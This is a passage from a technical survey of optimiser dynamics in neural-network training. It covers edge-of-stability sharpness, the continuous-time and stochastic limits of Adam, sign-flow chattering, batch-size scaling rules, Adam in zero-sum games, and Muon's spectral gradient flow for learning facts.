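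Litman proves something more general about the number 2/η. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ the curvature of the loss in the direction of that step, averaged along it with more weight near the start. By Taylor's theorem, the loss changes by exactly −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ). Adding up K steps and rearranging gives

weighted average of rₖ = 2/η − 2(f(w₀) − f(w_K))/(‖d₀‖² + … + ‖d_K₋₁‖²)

where each rₖ has weight ‖dₖ‖². If the squared step lengths add up to infinity while the loss stays bounded, the fraction vanishes and the average curvature tends to 2/η. In Litman's runs at four learning rates, the average did approach this value.

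Litman presents this as the reason training is forced to the edge from any starting point. But the theorem requires the sum of the squared steps to grow without bound, and on a well-behaved loss the sum stays finite. On the parabola 5x² with η = 0.05 and x₀ = 1, the sum is 1/3, and the formula gives 40 − 30 = 10, the parabola's own curvature. The identity therefore shows that if the sum grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average curvature must be 2/η. Explaining why the sum keeps growing for neural networks still requires progressive sharpening.

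### A bias of gradient flow that large steps undo

Confinement to low sharpness can change which solution a network learns. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study deep linear networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs are summed. Earlier work had used gradient flow to predict that a pathway that starts slightly ahead grows faster and ends up carrying the whole signal.

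To see why large steps change this, consider pathways of depth L that contribute σ₁, σ₂ and so on to a single target, with equal weights across the layers of each pathway. The derivative of a pathway's output with respect to one of its weights is then σ^(1 − 1/L). At zero loss, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of all these derivatives:

S = L(σ₁^(2 − 2/L) + σ₂^(2 − 2/L) + …)

Kim and Lee prove that, for depth L > 2, sharpness is smallest when all pathways contribute equally. With two pathways, depth 20 and a target of 1, the winner-takes-all solution has sharpness 20 and the even split has sharpness 10.7. Gradient descent can therefore settle at the winner-takes-all solution only if the step size η is below 0.1, whereas the even split remains stable up to about 0.187.

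In Kim and Lee's simulations, training with η above 0.1 began as gradient flow predicts, with one pathway taking over. Once the sharpness passed 2/η, oscillations moved part of the signal back to the other pathway until the sharpness fell back to that threshold. At η = 0.15, for example, the sharpness formula gives a split of about 77 to 23 between the pathways at the threshold. The formula is proved, but the explanation of how the signal moves back assumes self-stabilisation. Kim and Lee also saw rebalancing in a two-pathway tanh network, although nonlinear networks typically needed slightly larger steps to balance fully.

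## Adam and Muon

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. It has two memory parameters besides its step size η, and its continuous-time limit depends on how these parameters change as η shrinks. In one limit, the flow can reach a minimum in finite time, but the discrete algorithm then usually jumps back and forth across it. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has a closely related limit.

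### Adam's update

Let gₖ be the gradient at xₖ, exact or from a mini-batch. Adam keeps moving averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides one by the root of the other:

mₖ₊₁ = β₁mₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ, vₖ₊₁ = β₂vₖ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε)

All operations act on each coordinate separately. Both averages start at zero, so m̂ = mₖ₊₁/(1 − β₁ᵏ⁺¹) and v̂ = vₖ₊₁/(1 − β₂ᵏ⁺¹) correct the resulting bias toward zero. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

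A moving average with parameter β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, which is 10 for the default β₁ = 0.9 and 1,000 for the default β₂ = 0.999. If each step advances time by η, the average spans a time of about η/(1 − β). The continuous-time limit depends on how this span and the gradient noise change as η → 0.

| As η goes to zero | Time per step | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ and β₂ stay fixed, gradients are exact | η | Sign gradient flow, if ε is negligible |
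| 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ shrink like η | η | ODE for x, m and v |
| 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ shrink like η², noise grows like 1/η | η² | SDE for x, m and v |

### Sign gradient flow

With fixed β₁ and β₂, the memory spans ever less time, so m approaches the current gradient and v its square. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, prove that over any fixed time Adam then converges to the flow dx/dt = −∇f/(|∇f| + ε). For small ε this is close to sign gradient flow:

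dx/dt = −sign(∇f(x))

Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves at speed 1, however large or small that gradient is.

The proof assumes exact gradients. With noise, the steps can point the wrong way on average. Suppose β₁ = β₂ = 0 and a gradient is −1 in three mini-batches out of four and +5 in the fourth. The average gradient is +0.5, but the average sign is −0.5, so x tends to move uphill.

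Sign gradient flow can reach a minimum in finite time. If f is μ-strongly convex, then

df/dt = −‖∇f‖₁ ≤ −‖∇f‖ ≤ −√(2μ(f − f*))

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The square root of f − f* therefore falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2), and the flow arrives by time √(2(f(x₀) − f*)/μ). Ma and colleagues say that their version of this bound is loose for parabolas whose curvature is far from 1, but their calculation leaves the curvature out of the initial loss. With the curvature included, the bound gives the exact arrival time on every parabola.

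### Chattering around the minimum

On f(x) = ½x², sign gradient flow starting from x = 1 follows x(t) = 1 − t until it reaches zero at time 1, and then stays at zero. The table compares the flow with its two Euler discretisations and with gradient descent, using η = 0.3 for all three discrete methods.

| Step | Sign flow | Forward Euler | Implicit Euler | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
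| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |

Forward Euler is faster than gradient descent at first, but then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 forever, which engineers call chattering. Implicit Euler reaches the minimum exactly, provided that sign(0) may take any value between −1 and 1. On ½Sx², forward Euler's iterates are the same for every curvature S > 0. They never diverge, but they converge only if a step lands exactly on the minimum.

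Orlando Romero and Mouhacine Benosman analysed broader families of finite-time flows in 2020. One such flow is dx/dt = −∇f/‖∇f‖^α with 0 < α ≤ 1. With α = ½, it reaches the minimum of ½x² from x = 1 at time 2, whereas forward Euler with η = 0.3 ends up alternating between ±η²/4 = ±0.0225. The velocity has magnitude √|x|, whose slope is infinite at zero, so the minimum acts like one with infinite curvature and no positive step size is small enough for stability.

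The fast approach does survive discretisation. For an L-smooth loss with d parameters, one forward Euler step on sign gradient flow gives

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η‖∇f(xₖ)‖₁ + ½Ldη²

While ‖∇f‖₁ is at least Ldη, the last term cancels at most half of the decrease. Under strong convexity, the loss gap therefore falls to order η² within twice the flow's time bound and stays at that order. Reducing the gap further generally requires a smaller η.

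RMSProp, essentially Adam without momentum, has the same problem. Ma and colleagues find that on ½x² it ends up alternating between η/2 and −η/2. Near a minimum, v becomes tiny, so the effective step size approaches η/ε, which is 100,000 for η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The minimum is then stable only if its sharpness is below 0.00002. The central and rod flows for Adam average over oscillations of this kind.

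### Averages that keep their memory

To keep the memory's time span fixed, set 1 − β₁ = b₁η and 1 − β₂ = b₂η. The averages then remain as state variables:

dm/dt = b₁(∇f − m), dv/dt = b₂(∇f² + s − v), dx/dt = −m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here s is the variance of the gradient noise in each coordinate, and the correction factors in m̂ and v̂ become 1 − exp(−b₁t) and 1 − exp(−b₂t). *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Barakat and Bianchi, 2018) proves that Adam's interpolated iterates converge weakly to the solution of an ODE of this kind. Callisti and colleagues show that noise from a fixed batch size no longer moves x at random in this limit, but still enlarges v and so slows x down.

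With η = 0.001, Adam's defaults correspond to b₁ = 100 and b₂ = 1. Ma and colleagues trained a small image classifier on full batches and saw large spikes in the loss with these values. With b₁ = b₂ = 10 the loss oscillated quickly but only slightly, and with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 100 it blew up. An 18-layer ResNet trained on batches of 1,000 images also converged faster and more smoothly with similar values of β₁ and β₂ than with the defaults. These results concern training loss, not accuracy on new data. Ma and colleagues also point out that lowering η during training while keeping β₁ and β₂ fixed raises b₁ and b₂, which pushes Adam towards sign gradient flow.

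In *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Zheng and Song (2026) study networks trained to satisfy a differential equation and its boundary conditions at once. They use the ODE to analyse how the two parts of the loss share Adam's update, assuming that (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) is small (it is 0.01 at the defaults). Their analysis covers only the early phase of training, before the shares begin to spike and oscillate.

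### When noise dominates

Noise moves x in the limit only if it grows as η shrinks. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) explains the scaling with RMSProp on a linear loss. The gradient is a constant ḡ plus noise of standard deviation σ, and v settles near ḡ² + σ². If σ is much larger than ḡ, each update is about −(η/σ)gₖ. After k steps, x has moved by −kηḡ/σ on average, with variance kη².

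A change in σ leaves both quantities the same if η is proportional to 1/σ and k to 1/η². A step therefore covers a time η² instead of η. For Adam, let the noise have covariance σ²Σ, and set σ = σ₀/η, 1 − β₁ = c₁η², 1 − β₂ = c₂η² and ε = ε₀/η. With u = v/σ² and without the correction factors, the SDE is

dx = −m/(σ₀√u + ε₀) dt

dm = c₁(∇f − m)dt + c₁σ₀Σ^(1/2)dW

du = c₂(diag Σ − u)dt

The gradient does not appear in the last equation, so v measures only the noise. Malladi and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, averages under Adam and the SDE differ by at most order η² over a fixed time. They also show that no SDE approximation exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

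### The square-root scaling rule

Multiplying the batch size by κ divides σ by √κ. The SDE stays the same if we multiply η by √κ, multiply 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, and divide ε by √κ. For a batch four times as large, η = 0.001 becomes 0.002, β₁ = 0.9 becomes 0.6 and β₂ = 0.999 becomes 0.996, and training takes a quarter as many steps. If β₁ starts at 0.9, the rule works only up to κ = 10, because a larger κ would make β₁ negative.

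Stochastic gradient descent uses a linear rule instead. Adam divides by a quantity proportional to σ, so a batch κ times larger already makes its steps √κ times longer, and the learning rate only has to grow by the other factor of √κ.

When Malladi and colleagues applied the rule to two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, results at batch sizes 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3%. In larger experiments, results with small and large batches differed by at most 1.5% in test accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text. They also adapted the SVAG simulation to Adam, replacing each original step with l² steps of size η/l. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, results stayed close to those of ordinary Adam for l up to 8.

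*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* objects to the derivation for RMSProp. If v starts at the same value in both runs, u = v/σ² starts κ times higher with the larger batch, so the SDE has a different initial condition. The theorem still holds if the initial v for the larger batch is divided by κ, so that both runs start from the same u. A second objection, which is harder to resolve, is that the SDE applies mainly near convergence, where noise outweighs the gradient, so the rule may fail earlier in training. The paper proposes deriving scaling rules from quantities that should stay the same, such as a bound on the expected loss.

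### One source of noise, two Brownian motions

Callisti and colleagues look for all scalings that preserve both the memory and an effect of the noise. They find a one-parameter family in which the batch size scales as η^(2c) and both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ scale as η^(1+c), with c between 0 and 1. The ODE above is the case c = 0, and the SDE is the case c = 1. For c > 0, training can approach the limit only until the batch size reaches one example.

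They also derive equations of order 2 for the two end cases. In these, the equation for v contains a second Brownian motion, independent of the first, although mini-batch sampling is the only source of randomness. This happens because x responds to the noise ξ while v responds to its square. If ξ has mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, then ξ and ξ² − 1 are uncorrelated. Over many small steps their sums become jointly Gaussian, so being uncorrelated makes them independent.

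In simulations of RMSProp with six parameters, the errors shrank at the predicted second-order rate. However, the extra noise can make v negative, which cannot happen in the algorithm, so the proof requires a modified square root near zero.

### Adam in zero-sum games

On the game xy, sign gradient flow keeps |x| + |y| constant, so two players who follow it circle the equilibrium along a diamond. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derive a more accurate ODE for two players who both use Adam with exact gradients. When ε is negligible, one player lowers f by following

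dx/dt = −(∇ₓf + (η/2)K∇ₓ(‖∇ₓf‖₁ − ‖∇ᵧf‖₁))/|∇ₓf|

with K = (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂), and the other raises f by a matching equation. The local error is of order η³, compared with η² for the sign model, once the averages have forgotten their start. With default parameters and η = 0.001, this takes about 13,800 steps by their formula.

They compared the models on three functions of two variables: one with sixth-degree terms, xy − (½y² − ¼y⁴)/10, and (x² − y²)/10 + sin x cos y. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), the new ODE stayed close to Adam on all three. The sign flow either diverged or approached a different equilibrium on the last two. All the tests used β₂ ≤ 0.9. At the default parameters and η = 0.001, the coefficient (η/2)K is −0.99, so the correction is no longer small.

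Near an equilibrium the gradients approach zero and ε dominates the denominator. Adam then acts like momentum with a fixed step size, and β₂ has no effect on stability. Feng and colleagues derive the exact range of stable step sizes for both the ODE and the algorithm. The table applies their formulas to f = xy + (x² − y²)/20, where the squared terms pull each player slightly towards the equilibrium. Feng and colleagues put ε inside the square root, so the step-size limits are multiples of √ε.

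| β₁ | Largest stable η, algorithm | Largest stable η, ODE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0105 | 0.0106 |
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| −0.9 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| −0.99 | 0.10 | 40 |

Lower momentum allows longer steps, the opposite of what happens in minimisation. The ODE predicts that the allowed step length keeps growing as β₁ decreases to −1, but for the algorithm the trend reverses. On xy, which lacks the inward pull, the limit on step length is zero, and Adam diverges for every choice of parameters.

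The correction also affects the size of the gradients. In minimisation, a larger K favours regions with small gradients. In a game where the interaction dominates, each player's correction mainly changes the opponent's gradient, with the opposite sign. Feng and colleagues therefore predict smaller gradients with a smaller β₁ and a larger β₂. They reached this prediction only by comparing the sizes of terms, so they tested it on generative adversarial networks with ordinary mini-batch Adam. On two image datasets and two architectures, gradients changed as predicted, and the runs with smaller gradients tended to produce better images by a standard automatic score.

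### Muon and spectral gradient flow

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix W as a whole. It averages the gradients into a momentum matrix M with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is now the diagonal matrix of positive singular values. It then replaces them all with 1:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

In practice a few matrix multiplications approximate UVᵀ. Write msign(M) for UVᵀ. With fixed momentum and exact gradients, the limit is spectral gradient flow:

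dW/dt = −msign(∇L(W))

where L is the loss. For a matrix with a single entry this is sign gradient flow, so Muon with a fixed step can chatter too.

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, use this flow to study how a simplified one-layer transformer learns facts such as (France, capital) → Paris. There are S subjects and R relations, with S ≥ R, and all pairs are equally common, so each subject appears no more often than each relation. In their setting, the probability of the correct answer is the product of a subject part and a relation part, so they can compute when each part reaches a given accuracy.

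Under gradient flow, the subject part takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relation part, up to logarithmic factors. After learning the relation but before learning the subject, the model tends to name the capital of the wrong country. Under spectral gradient flow, the two parts take about the same time, because setting the gradient's singular values to 1 removes the advantage of the more frequent relations. This also counteracts the gradient's shrinking as the answers improve. To reach an error δ, gradient flow takes time proportional to 1/δ, up to logarithmic factors, while the time for spectral gradient flow grows only logarithmically with 1/δ.

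Rotating the word vectors changes these results for sign gradient flow, because the sign of each entry depends on the choice of axes, but not for gradient flow or spectral flow. With S = 64 and R = 16, the predicted ratio of learning times is about 2 for gradient flow and 1 for spectral flow. For sign gradient flow, it ranges from 1/8 to 4 depending on the word vectors, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

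Li and colleagues then trained the one-layer model with the discrete optimisers, using mini-batches, momentum and Muon's usual approximation of UVᵀ. They measured time as the sum of the step sizes and found that the learning-time ratio depended on S and R as predicted. They also confirmed that Muon's learning time grows only logarithmically with 1/δ.

A test on a 35-million-parameter language model used 8,192 fictional people with six attributes each. Muon reduced subject errors much earlier than stochastic gradient descent, with AdamW in between, but all three reached similar accuracy after 30,000 steps. Relation errors were far smaller than subject errors under every optimiser. The test supports the claim that Muon learns subjects sooner, but not the claim that it learns subjects and relations at the same speed in a realistic model.
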